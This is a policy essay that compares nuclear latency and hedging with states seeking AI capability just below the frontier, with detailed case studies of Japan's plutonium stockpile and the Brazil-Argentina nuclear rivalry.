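# Nuclear latency as a model for states that want AI capability just short of the frontier

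## What nuclear latency and hedging are, and why they are applied to AI

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. Japan, the usual example, has a large civilian nuclear industry, has had the technology to separate plutonium since the 1970s, and could probably build a weapon within months. Some states acquired this capacity through generating electricity. Others built or kept it on purpose so that they could make a bomb sooner if they ever wanted one, which scholars call nuclear hedging.

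A few writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether states without the most advanced AI systems could take a similar approach by staying somewhat behind the leaders, spending far less, and keeping the means to catch up quickly if foreign suppliers cut them off. How much these states can learn from the nuclear record depends on details of how bombs are made and how governments control the technology.

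### Fissile material, the slow step

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, sustaining a chain reaction. In practice the core is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which occurs naturally in usable quantities. Mined uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variety that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, typically by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, puts ordinary reactor fuel at 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the lowest concentration practicable for a weapon at 20 per cent, and the usual weapon grade at over 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing then separates it from the spent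 fuel.

Both technologies also serve civilian power, since enrichment plants make reactor fuel and reactors can burn recycled plutonium. Carlson (2022) notes that states seeking weapons have usually tried to build such plants in secret. But a state can also build them openly as part of its electricity industry, and so acquire the hardest part of a weapons programme.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants take years to master. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) reproduces figures that the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compiled from national programmes. Of eighteen countries interested in centrifuge enrichment, seven succeeded in producing material, and significant production took fourteen years on average. Of nineteen interested in reprocessing, thirteen succeeded, taking ten years on average. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned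 against using these averages as forecasts, since they mix rich industrial states with poor ones, and early programmes with later ones that faced tighter export controls.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activity, measures fissile material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that this planning figure for inspectors allows for losses in manufacture and, contrary to common belief, is above the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can hardly afford.

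Breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decides, to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. Analysts rely on it because fissile material is the bottleneck and because outsiders can observe and count it better than anything else in a weapons programme. But breakout time doesn't include the time needed to build a weapon. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated in 1977 that a state that already had fissile material would need up to a year more to turn it into metal, design and build a device, and test it. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided the whole process into 196 tasks and calculated that a state starting from a prototype enrichment plant would need about four years. Sagan criticises both estimates for relying on American experience, which other states' experience may not match.

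### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Sagan defines latency as how quickly a government could build a nuclear weapon, starting from its current technology, if it chose to. He distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, the ability to build one eventually without foreign help. By his account, no nuclear-armed state has ever built its weapons without foreign help; even the American and Soviet programmes drew on German scientists and on allies or spies.

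Scholars have often confused the two. One dataset, which scored countries on general industrial indicators such as car assembly and nitric acid production, placed Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Public debate made a similar mistake. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how for a bomb, which would matter if they also had the fissile material. Campaigners and officials dropped the condition and claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, in one version within months.

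More recent counts are stricter and include only states that have operated an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, find 32 such states and ten that have obtained weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count 31 between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to build arsenals. *Atomic Ambiguity* uses the same 31 but compares them with thirteen states "once or currently armed", probably because it includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their territory after 1991. The totals depend on the coding rules, but on any of these counts roughly thirty states have had the means to make a bomb and only about a third of them have made one.

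The idea of hedging as a policy in its own right comes from Ariel Levite, who later became a senior official of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote *Never Say Never Again* to explain why 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear-armed states had been wrong. Part of his answer was that many governments had hedged, following a strategy between pursuing weapons and abandoning the effort. He gave the United States most of the credit for a political climate in which would-be nuclear states held back, and he thought some of them might resume work if circumstances changed.

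Sagan's later definition of hedging, from 2011, is narrower. It covers only deliberate action by a government to make a future weapons programme easier, so a state that acquired the same plants for other reasons is latent but not hedging. *Dynamic institutionalization*, a study of Japan's nuclear industry, adopts Sagan's wording and concludes that Japan has no hedge, because domestic politics and the lack of a permanent site for spent fuel explain its plutonium programme.

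A threshold state has gone further. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define it as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Besides fissile material, such a state needs progress on warhead design and on missiles or aircraft to carry the weapon, some military preparation to handle and use it, and a policy for holding back in the meantime. A state that has already made the cores and components has passed the threshold even if it has not put them together. India and Pakistan were in that position in the 1990s, hours or days from an assembled bomb. The political scientists Tristan Volpe and Matthew Fuhrmann have developed theories about the leverage a state gains by stopping short of a bomb, Fuhrmann in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*.

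Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capacity that a state has built up without planning for a weapons option. Scholars who count latent states use it for the capacity itself, whatever the motive. The broader usage is more practical because the motive is usually in dispute.

### Capacity and intention

The plants alone reveal little about whether a state will build nuclear weapons. Of the 32 states with them in Whitlark and Mehta's data, ten got the bomb, seventeen had a weapons programme at some point but did not end up with weapons, and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a programme. In their statistical analysis, alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity predicted which states acquired the technology, while energy needs generally did not.

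That finding makes the innocent explanation seem weak, but it is far from showing that latent states want weapons. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence agencies and scholars have repeatedly concluded that governments intended to build weapons when those governments had little or no desire to, because the analysts did not seriously consider other motives. Sagan adds that a state's leadership may itself be undecided or divided. He proposes calling this "ambivalence" to distinguish it from nuclear ambiguity, the term analysts use when outsiders cannot tell what a state is planning.

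Countries also have commercial reasons to want an enrichment plant. Russia holds more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States has passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that countries are considering enriching their own uranium in case supply is interrupted. A country that did so would be hedging against a fuel shortage and would gain nuclear latency as a side effect.

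Other governments have to decide how to respond to a state's nuclear plants before they can be sure of its motives, and they know that a new leader could put the plants to a different use. A state with peaceful aims may therefore face suspicion or pressure because of what it could do.

### The treaty and the American agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members agree not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which in practice has included enrichment and reprocessing. They also accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering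 International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*; in India, Israel and Pakistan they cover only particular facilities and materials. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture", and a member may withdraw for reasons of national security with ninety days' notice. Levite and Dalton see this leeway as part of the original bargain, because many governments would renounce weapons only if they could keep an option for an extreme emergency. Inspectors verify whether a state's declarations of nuclear material and activities are correct and complete, but no international body has a standing mandate to investigate warhead design or delivery systems.

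Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act adds a further control by requiring the United States to conclude a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to it. These "123 agreements" often give Washington a veto over enrichment and reprocessing, at least where American material or equipment is involved. Washington uses this power unevenly. It consented to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing in 1988 but has not given South Korea equivalent permission, though both are American allies and NPT members. Levite and Dalton observe that an active public movement in South Korea for a threshold capability clouds the country's case that its aims are civilian. How close each country could come to a weapon has depended a good deal on what the United States, its main supplier, would permit.

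### The same questions about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. It is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because it is expensive, can be counted, and depends on equipment that few companies can supply. The likeness is loose, because unlike the plutonium in a bomb, chips can train one model after another, and anyone who holds a finished model can copy it at almost no cost.

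Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, called open-weight models, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them. These models give a state a finished product that it did not have to make, which no nuclear hedger could get lawfully. In October 2026, American companies hold the frontier, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The United States is the leading state here because its firms are ahead and its government can restrict other countries' access to chips, cloud services or the models themselves.

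AI latency, a term from a proposal for Europe published by the law and security outlet *Lawfare*, is the capacity to build or deploy a good-enough model quickly if access to foreign frontier models is lost. The motive is closer to that of a country that wants its own enrichment plant in case fuel imports stop than to that of a country that wants to be able to build a bomb quickly. The AI counterpart of breakout time is scale-up time, measured from a government's decision to a working model at a stated level of capability. The level has to be stated because the frontier moves. Eight kilograms of plutonium is still enough for a bomb, as it was when the IAEA chose that figure, but a model that matched the best in the world a year ago no longer does. A state that stops improving its capability therefore falls further behind the frontier every month.

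Applying this model to AI raises a technical and economic question and a political one. The first is whether a state can stay just below a moving frontier at a cost it can afford, and remain ready to scale up in time for it to matter. The second is whether a leading state would let others have what they need to stop relying on it for AI. Nuclear hedgers needed their suppliers and rivals to tolerate their hedging, and some were tolerated while others faced sanctions or air strikes.

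## Japan: a plutonium stockpile without a weapon

Japan has tens of tons of separated plutonium and no nuclear weapons. It reached that position with American consent, over two decades in which its government publicly renounced nuclear weapons, secretly studied them and built a civilian industry that could supply the material for one. Analysts still disagree about whether Japan wanted the option of building a weapon or only a civilian nuclear industry.

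### Renouncing the bomb, 1964 to 1976

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The following January, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to promise to use nuclear weapons against China if war broke out. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) reports that McNamara and President Lyndon Johnson agreed. Under this kind of promise, which specialists call extended deterrence or the nuclear umbrella, the United States undertakes to defend an ally by all means, including nuclear weapons, so that the ally does not need its own. Sato told Johnson that he could not announce the promise at home. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) traces the Japanese anti-nuclear movement to 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. By early 1955, about 32 million of Japan's 88 million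 people had signed a petition for a ban.

In December 1967 Sato set out Japan's three non-nuclear principles in parliament, saying that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them in. He was then negotiating the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the war and where it stored nuclear weapons (Kuramitsu 2026, *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*). The principles were weaker than they seemed. A secret understanding of 1960 already let American ships carry nuclear weapons through Japanese waters without consulting Tokyo, and in 1969 Sato and President Richard Nixon secretly agreed that the weapons could return to Okinawa in extreme circumstances. Sato also described the principles and reliance on the American nuclear umbrella as "pillars" of the same policy, and in private he called the principles "nonsense".

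Between 1968 and 1970 the Japanese government secretly examined whether Japan could and should make nuclear weapons. The technical report, from 1968, found that Japan could build a few bombs without much difficulty. The political report, from 1970, advised against it. Albessard notes that another official study, in 1995, also found that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

Even so, Foreign Ministry officials proposed in a 1969 policy study that Japan maintain the economic and technical potential to produce nuclear weapons, whether or not it joined the NPT, and prevent others from interfering with that potential. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after years of argument inside the government that the Wilson Center has documented from Japanese archives. Samuels and Schoff add that Japan delayed ratification until the United States had given it much more freedom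 to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel.

Parliament adopted the three principles in a resolution in 1971, and in April 1976 a lower-house committee called on the government to follow them "under all circumstances". Successive governments have declined to make them law. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had his legal advisers declare that the constitution allowed Japan to possess nuclear weapons for self-defence, and later leaders have repeated this view. The binding limits are the NPT and the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, which restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

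### The Tokai dispute and American consent

Japan's first reprocessing plant, a pilot-scale facility at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, was ready to start in 1977. The 1973 oil embargo had alarmed Japan, which got about three-quarters of its energy from the Middle East, and its planners wanted plutonium for fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. But the spent fuel for Tokai came from American-supplied uranium, so Japan needed American agreement to reprocess it.

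President Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 intending to stop the spread of this technology, three years after India had tested a nuclear device. In February, an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat that people were wrong to think plutonium from power reactors was unfit for weapons, according to declassified Japanese records reported by The Japan Times (2013). Carter then deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and asked Japan to reconsider its own plans. In *State Department Views on the Partial Response to PD-8*, Mink (1977) informed the deputy secretary of state in April that Japan's position was firm.

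Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador in Tokyo, called Tokai the most critical issue between the two countries. Carter had him tell Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda that the president would deal with it personally. American and Japanese experts then spent two weeks in Japan looking for a way to run the plant that would satisfy both governments. At the end of July, *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) set out the choices. Carter had wanted to stop the plant from opening, but according to The Japan Times (2003), he gave way because Mansfield persuaded him that refusing would damage future relations with Japan.

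Under the agreement of September 1977, Japan could reprocess up to 99 tons of spent fuel at Tokai. It would store the plutonium for an initial two years without converting it to reactor fuel. *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article from the period, reports that Japan also accepted the American view that plutonium posed a serious proliferation danger and that recycling it in ordinary reactors was not yet ready for commercial use. The agreement only postponed the dispute. The two governments extended the arrangement into 1981, and by November 1980 Japan wanted a second plant, according to the State Department's *US-Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai-Mura Reprocessing Facility* (1980).

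Carter's officials stayed divided throughout. Some wanted smooth relations with Tokyo and others feared growing plutonium stockpiles, The Japan Times (2017) reported when their memos became public. Tokyo claimed a right to resource self-sufficiency, but American officials had learned that private Japanese projections of nuclear capacity were about half the official ones, which weakened the case that Japan needed plutonium soon. The officials who wanted to give Japan a general licence lost the argument under Carter, but their view later became American policy.

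The US-Japan nuclear cooperation agreement that took effect in July 1988 replaced case-by-case approvals with advance consent for Japan to reprocess American-origin fuel at agreed facilities under safeguards. Either government may suspend the consent if it sees a significantly greater risk of proliferation or a threat to its own security. The first thirty-year term ended in July 2018, and the agreement now remains in force until either side ends it with six months' notice.

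### Rokkasho and the stockpile

Tokai was too small for Japan's reactor fleet, so the power companies paid plants in Britain and France to reprocess their fuel. They also planned a commercial plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of Japan's main island. Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, but the plant is still incomplete. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), a government body, expected the plant to be completed in the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and to produce its first plutonium the following fiscal year. The operator of the Tokai plant is decommissioning it.

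Japan therefore separated no plutonium in 2025, and it loaded none into reactors. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, reported a stock of 44.4 tons at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tons in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. The domestic stock grew from 8.6 tons a year earlier only because 1.3 tons returned from France, already made into mixed oxide (MOX) fuel for the Takahama power station. MOX is a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides that ordinary reactors can burn. Another 201 tons of plutonium remain in unreprocessed spent fuel.

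The total has hardly changed since the end of 2011, when it was 44.3 tons, including 9.3 tons in Japan. Over that period the country shut its reactors after the Fukushima accident, restarted some of them and repeatedly postponed Rokkasho. Plutonium-239, the main ingredient, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while AI chips and models are far less durable.

The Commission's policy since July 2018 has been to reduce the stock. It forecasts that the stock will fall slightly to 43.6 tons by March 2028, then rise to as much as 45.0 tons a year later if Rokkasho runs as planned. Plutonium from the new plant will take about four years to be made into fuel and reach a power station, and the fuel factory will not start production until fiscal 2030.

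### From tons to warheads

Dividing the stock by the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms gives a rough count of the weapons it could supply.

| Where the plutonium was at the end of 2025 | Kilograms | Divided by 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,781 | about 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plants in Japan | 3,907 | about 490 |
| Reactors and research facilities in Japan | 2,224 | about 280 |
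| **All in Japan** | **9,911** | **about 1,240** |
| Britain | 21,693 | about 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | about 1,600 |
| **Total** | **44,392** | **about 5,550** |

This division gives about 5,500 warheads, the figure that China's ambassador to Russia, Zhang Hanhui, used in an article for the Russian state news agency TASS, *Japan has enough plutonium to make 5.500 nuclear warheads*. The figure may understate how many warheads the material could make, because a competent designer needs less than 8 kilograms for each, but it far overstates how many weapons Japan could soon have.

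More than three-quarters of the plutonium is in Europe and normally returns only as finished fuel for Japanese power reactors. The stock in Japan is mostly MOX powder and fuel assemblies, so a weapon-maker would first have to separate the plutonium chemically from the uranium and turn it into metal. About two-thirds of the plutonium is fissile, whereas weapon-grade plutonium is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. The other isotopes generate heat and emit neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. This makes a weapon harder to design, but American officials have maintained since the 1970s that reactor-grade plutonium can still make a reliable one.

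Safeguards would also give other countries warning. The IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all nuclear material in Japan had stayed in peaceful use in 2025, and it found no sign of undeclared activity. Its inspectors compare Japan's records with physical measurements. In 2025 the two differed by 3.2 kilograms at the reprocessing plants, less than half a significant quantity. The Cabinet Office attributes such differences to measurement error and to plutonium that sticks to equipment. Japan could expel the inspectors or openly seize the material, but it could hardly take enough for an arsenal without anyone noticing.

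### How long a first weapon would take

Estimates of how long Japan would need to build nuclear weapons run from six months or less to at least ten years. Samuels and Schoff point out that analysts often mean different things, with some estimating the time to a single bomb and others the time to an arsenal that could survive an attack and strike back. A secret 2006 study for the Japanese government used a goal between these two, a warhead small enough for a missile, and estimated that trial production was at least three to five years away.

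The shorter estimates rely on what Japan already has. Besides the plutonium, it has researchers who are expert in high-speed radiography, the behaviour of metals under shock and the shaping of explosives, all of which matter to weapon design and also have civilian uses. Its space agency has built large solid-fuel rockets, a type suited to missiles, and has practised controlled atmospheric re-entry.

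The longer estimates account for Japan's lack of warhead design expertise, a reliable delivery vehicle and a safe place to test, and for its limited experience of working plutonium metal. Japan also lacks the command system and the means of hiding weapons that a usable arsenal needs. Submarines would be the safest place for an arsenal in a small and crowded country, but Japan has never built one that carries ballistic missiles.

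Samuels and Schoff think Japan would more likely use highly enriched uranium than reactor-grade plutonium, because Rokkasho also has an enrichment plant with sophisticated centrifuges. In that case, the 44 tons of plutonium would matter little, and the time needed to build a weapon would depend on how quickly Japan could reconfigure those centrifuges and enrich enough uranium.

"Months" is therefore a fair estimate only for one crude device, made by a government that already had a working design. Japan has the fissile material that Levite and Dalton require of a threshold state, but there is no public evidence of the warhead work and military preparation they also require. Albessard adds that China, North Korea and Russia would learn of a programme before it produced anything, and he expects them to retaliate. Japan would then be in more danger than before it started the programme, and would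 remain so until it had a usable arsenal, not just a first device.

### Why Japan has kept the capacity

Samuels and Schoff read Japan's record as a deliberate hedge. In their account, Japan has repeatedly asked Washington to reconfirm the US nuclear umbrella and has kept up the foundations of a weapons programme in case the umbrella fails. They point to the Foreign Ministry's 1969 study and to Japan's persistence with breeder reactors after other countries, above all the United States, had given them up as too costly and dangerous. After the 2011 Fukushima accident threatened the nuclear industry, senior politicians defended it in military terms. Satoshi Morimoto, defence minister in 2012, called nuclear power the basis of a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, wanted to keep commercial reactors because they would let Japan make a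 warhead quickly.

These remarks are good evidence of what some politicians valued about the industry by 2012, but weaker evidence of why Japan built it. Albessard concludes that nobody can prove a coordinated strategy of latency at the top of government, and historians have questioned whether Sato's cabinet ever meant to preserve a weapons capability. Japan has also given up technology that a determined hedger would have protected. In 2006 it cancelled the M-V, its large solid-fuel rocket, to save money, although some members of parliament wanted to keep the technology for its military potential. It had already cut back laser enrichment in 2001 because the process was inefficient. A defender of the hedging interpretation could reply that ten tons of plutonium at home is more than any arsenal would need, so leaving the rest in Europe and finishing Rokkasho decades late did not weaken the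 hedge.

Energy policy and waste explain those delays more simply. Japan began the fuel cycle to reduce its dependence on imported fuel, and it has continued partly because the spent fuel has nowhere else to go. The Associated Press (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reported in June that Japan was running out of storage space and had no viable plan for permanent disposal. Aomori prefecture accepted spent fuel from the rest of Japan on the understanding that Rokkasho would reprocess it, and in 1998 it obtained a written commitment that the fuel would be removed if the project failed. If the government cancelled the plant, it might have to send the fuel back to power stations with little room for it, and some reactors might then have to shut down. So ministers with no interest in weapons have a strong reason to keep an uneconomic plant going. The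 study of Japan's nuclear industry that concludes Japan has no hedge relies on much the same reasoning.

Another argument is that the capacity has served mainly to influence the United States. In 1971 Takuya Kubo, head of the Defence Agency's policy bureau, argued in a memo that nuclear weapons would be of little use to Japan, because it would lose more than it gained in any nuclear exchange and its enemies would doubt that it would ever use them. He still recommended a structure that would let Japan develop a considerable nuclear armament at any time. He reasoned that the United States would then worry about proliferation and want to maintain the alliance, including its nuclear guarantee.

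Japanese leaders have since reminded Washington of the option at moments of doubt, and the United States has usually reassured them afterward. Taro Aso, then foreign minister, did so after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice visited Tokyo that month to reaffirm the American commitment. Tristan Volpe uses Japan as evidence that latency gives a state bargaining power. But it is hard to tell how much the reminders achieved, because the United States might have reassured its ally after a North Korean test anyway, for its own reasons.

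Energy needs and waste management best explain the size and location of the stockpile and the survival of Rokkasho. But the 1969 and 1971 papers show that senior officials knew about the military potential and wrote down why they wanted to keep it, so it is difficult to call it an accident. Kubo saw the hedge and the diplomatic lever as one policy. The plants would be there so that Japan could arm, and that possibility would keep the United States close enough that Japan never had to. Evidence is lacking that his view, or the Foreign Ministry's, determined what the government built.

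### What Washington gained

In 1977 the United States avoided a rupture with Japan, its most important Asian ally, over the plant Japan had already finished at Tokai. It also obtained limits on how much the plant could process and a pause in the use of plutonium as fuel. Under the 1988 agreement it kept legal rights over material of American origin, including the right to suspend consent. Japan might otherwise have tried to build its nuclear industry with less American fuel and fewer conditions.

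Japan remained in the NPT under full safeguards, and in 1998 it signed the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The United States also continued to influence the stockpile. In July 2018, the month the agreement's first thirty-year term ended, Japan promised to reduce the stockpile. Pressure from the United States and China affected the decision, according to a Reuters report cited in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*.

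American consent to reprocessing probably did not cause Japan to forgo nuclear weapons, since the government's own studies had already advised against them and Japan had ratified the NPT before Carter took office. Consent did more to secure the alliance, with American bases in Japan and a Japanese government that relied on American protection. But it also left Japan with a plutonium stock that other states cite as a threat, and it set a precedent that South Korea has complained about ever since Washington declined to give it the same terms.

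### The debate under Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. In parliament on 11 November she would not confirm that the three principles would stay in Japan's national security documents, which her government was about to revise, and described them as a policy guideline "at this stage". In a 2024 book she had called the principle against bringing nuclear weapons into the country unrealistic for a state that expects American nuclear protection, but accepted that Japan might continue not to possess or produce them.

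The question has become more pressing because the United States plans to put nuclear-armed cruise missiles on attack submarines by about 2034, and Kuramitsu expects those submarines to pass through Japanese waters and call at Japanese ports. The government could use an exception that Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, set out in 2010. He said that if Japan's security depended on a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide, stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public.

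The ruling Liberal Democratic Party won a large election victory in February 2026, and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called in June for a "realistic review" of the ban. From July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, repeatedly urged a discussion of nuclear policy "without taboo". On 14 October Takaichi told parliament that there was still room to discuss the wording, according to a report in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* relayed in Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Nearly 10,000 people protested outside parliament on 30 October, according to Global Times' *Koizumi uses China, Russia as pretext to adjust nuclear policy* (2026). Xinhua and Global Times both belong to the Chinese state. By 10 November the government was leaning toward keeping the three principles and writing the substance of Okada's exception into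 the documents, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The government intends to finish the documents by the end of the year.

Public opinion is less settled than the protests suggest. In an *Asahi* poll in August 2025, 69 per cent supported upholding the principles. By December, support had fallen to 46 per cent in a *Nikkei* poll, with 39 per cent in favour of a review, though the two newspapers may have worded their questions differently.

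None of these proposals calls for Japan to make its own bomb. An adviser to Takaichi told reporters in December 2025 that the country should possess nuclear weapons, but Albessard finds that open advocates remain on the fringes of the debate. He reads the proposals as attempts to strengthen the alliance. Kuramitsu thinks that a clearer rule on American weapons could reduce any incentive for a Japanese programme. If so, a stronger American nuclear umbrella would make the stockpile less important.

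China treats Japan's plutonium stockpile and its nuclear weapons policy as one issue. China Military Online's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026) reports that a Chinese defence ministry spokesman claimed in June 2026 that Japan had accumulated plutonium far beyond civilian needs and that its pursuit of nuclear weapons was now a real threat. On 30 July his colleague Jiang Bin called Japan a nuclear-threshold state with 44.4 tons of separated plutonium and the ability to break out rapidly. Xinhua's *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line"* (2026) also quotes Jiang describing any breach of the three non-nuclear principles as a serious violation of the NPT.

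The legal part of this argument is weak. The principles are Japanese policy, and the treaty forbids Japan to make or acquire nuclear weapons. A port call by an American submarine under American command would do neither. The complaint about the surplus is stronger, since the Japan Atomic Energy Commission itself wants the stock smaller and expects it to grow again when Rokkasho opens. But outsiders can make that complaint because Japan publishes its holdings to the kilogram, whereas the Cabinet Office's table of national plutonium stocks at the end of 2024 lists China's as "unreported".

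## Brazil and Argentina: rivals who kept the technology and inspected each other

Japan built its nuclear capacity openly, with American consent and international inspectors in its plants. Argentina and Brazil built theirs partly in secret, outside the NPT and against American opposition, while their armed forces kept plans for a war with each other. By 1987 both could enrich uranium. Neither made a bomb, and since the early 1990s each has sent inspectors into the other's nuclear plants.

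Much of what historians know about how this happened comes from a March 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro, where former diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries answered questions about newly declassified cables. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript with an analysis in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. They warn that the former officials tended to make the cooperation sound smoother than the documents show, partly because both countries use its success to argue against more intrusive inspection.

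### Two programmes and the pressure against them

Both governments refused to join the NPT, which in their view gave special rights to the established nuclear powers and kept everyone else dependent on them. They accepted inspection of nuclear plants they imported, but not of plants they built themselves. In 1978 the United States passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which stopped exports of nuclear technology to countries that did not open all their plants to inspection.

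After Argentina sold Peru a reactor, the Carter administration suspended supplies of the low-enriched uranium the reactor needed. The United States also objected when Argentina tried to buy a third power reactor and a Swiss plant for making heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Argentine officials later said they built a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia because the Peruvian reactor had lost its fuel supply. The military government announced in November 1983, weeks before handing power to an elected president, that Argentina could enrich uranium. The pilot plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force uranium gas through porous barriers that uranium-235 passes through slightly faster than uranium-238. Argentina was also developing reprocessing at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

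Brazil first tried to buy the technology. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply up to eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing plants, all under IAEA safeguards. The United States opposed the deal, and according to Spektor's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015), Carter persuaded West Germany in 1977 to withhold the enrichment and reprocessing technology. West German firms still shared an experimental enrichment method, the jet nozzle, but it used too much electricity to compete with centrifuges. The reactor contract survived, although only one of the planned reactors has started up.

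In 1979 Brazil's armed forces started what became known as the parallel programme, a set of small research projects, some of them secret, outside international safeguards. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories and budgets. Spektor attributes this arrangement to competition between the services for scarce money and finds no grand strategic plan behind it. Mallea and colleagues report that Brazil bought small quantities of highly enriched uranium from China, acquired centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe, and paid for much of the work by trading uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil. The navy, which wanted a reactor for submarines and argued against making weapons, won most of the money and authority. Its centrifuges at Aramar, near Iperó in São Paulo state, gave Brazil the enrichment capability it announced in 1987.

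Mallea and colleagues, the historian Carlo Patti and the political scientist Jacques Hymans all find that officials in both countries had come to see the Carter administration as a threat to their national programmes. Each government responded by putting more effort into its own enrichment technology and hiding some of the work.

### From the dam dispute to visits to secret plants

The most serious quarrel between Brazil and Argentina in the 1970s was over the Itaipu hydroelectric dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. During the dispute, Brazil and Argentina drafted nuclear cooperation agreements four times but never concluded one. They settled the dispute in 1979, when Argentina accepted the dam and Brazil accepted Argentina as a signatory to the treaty on the river's use. In May 1980 Brazil's military president,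 João Figueiredo, who had lived in Argentina as a child, became the first Brazilian head of state to visit the country since 1935. The two governments signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement on that trip, while both countries were still dictatorships.

Argentina's 1983 announcement tested the new relationship. Its president told Brazil first, by letter. The letter leaked to *Folha de São Paulo*, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. Brazilian officials were surprised but not especially alarmed. A diplomat from their embassy in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that the supply could not power the compressors for enrichment on a significant scale. Brazil's nuclear establishment nonetheless stepped up its own enrichment work.

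Five months later, Brazilian diplomats informally proposed that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Both had long claimed a right to "peaceful" explosions for work such as digging canals, but these require the same device as a weapon. Argentina agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in its government and had to withdraw the offer.

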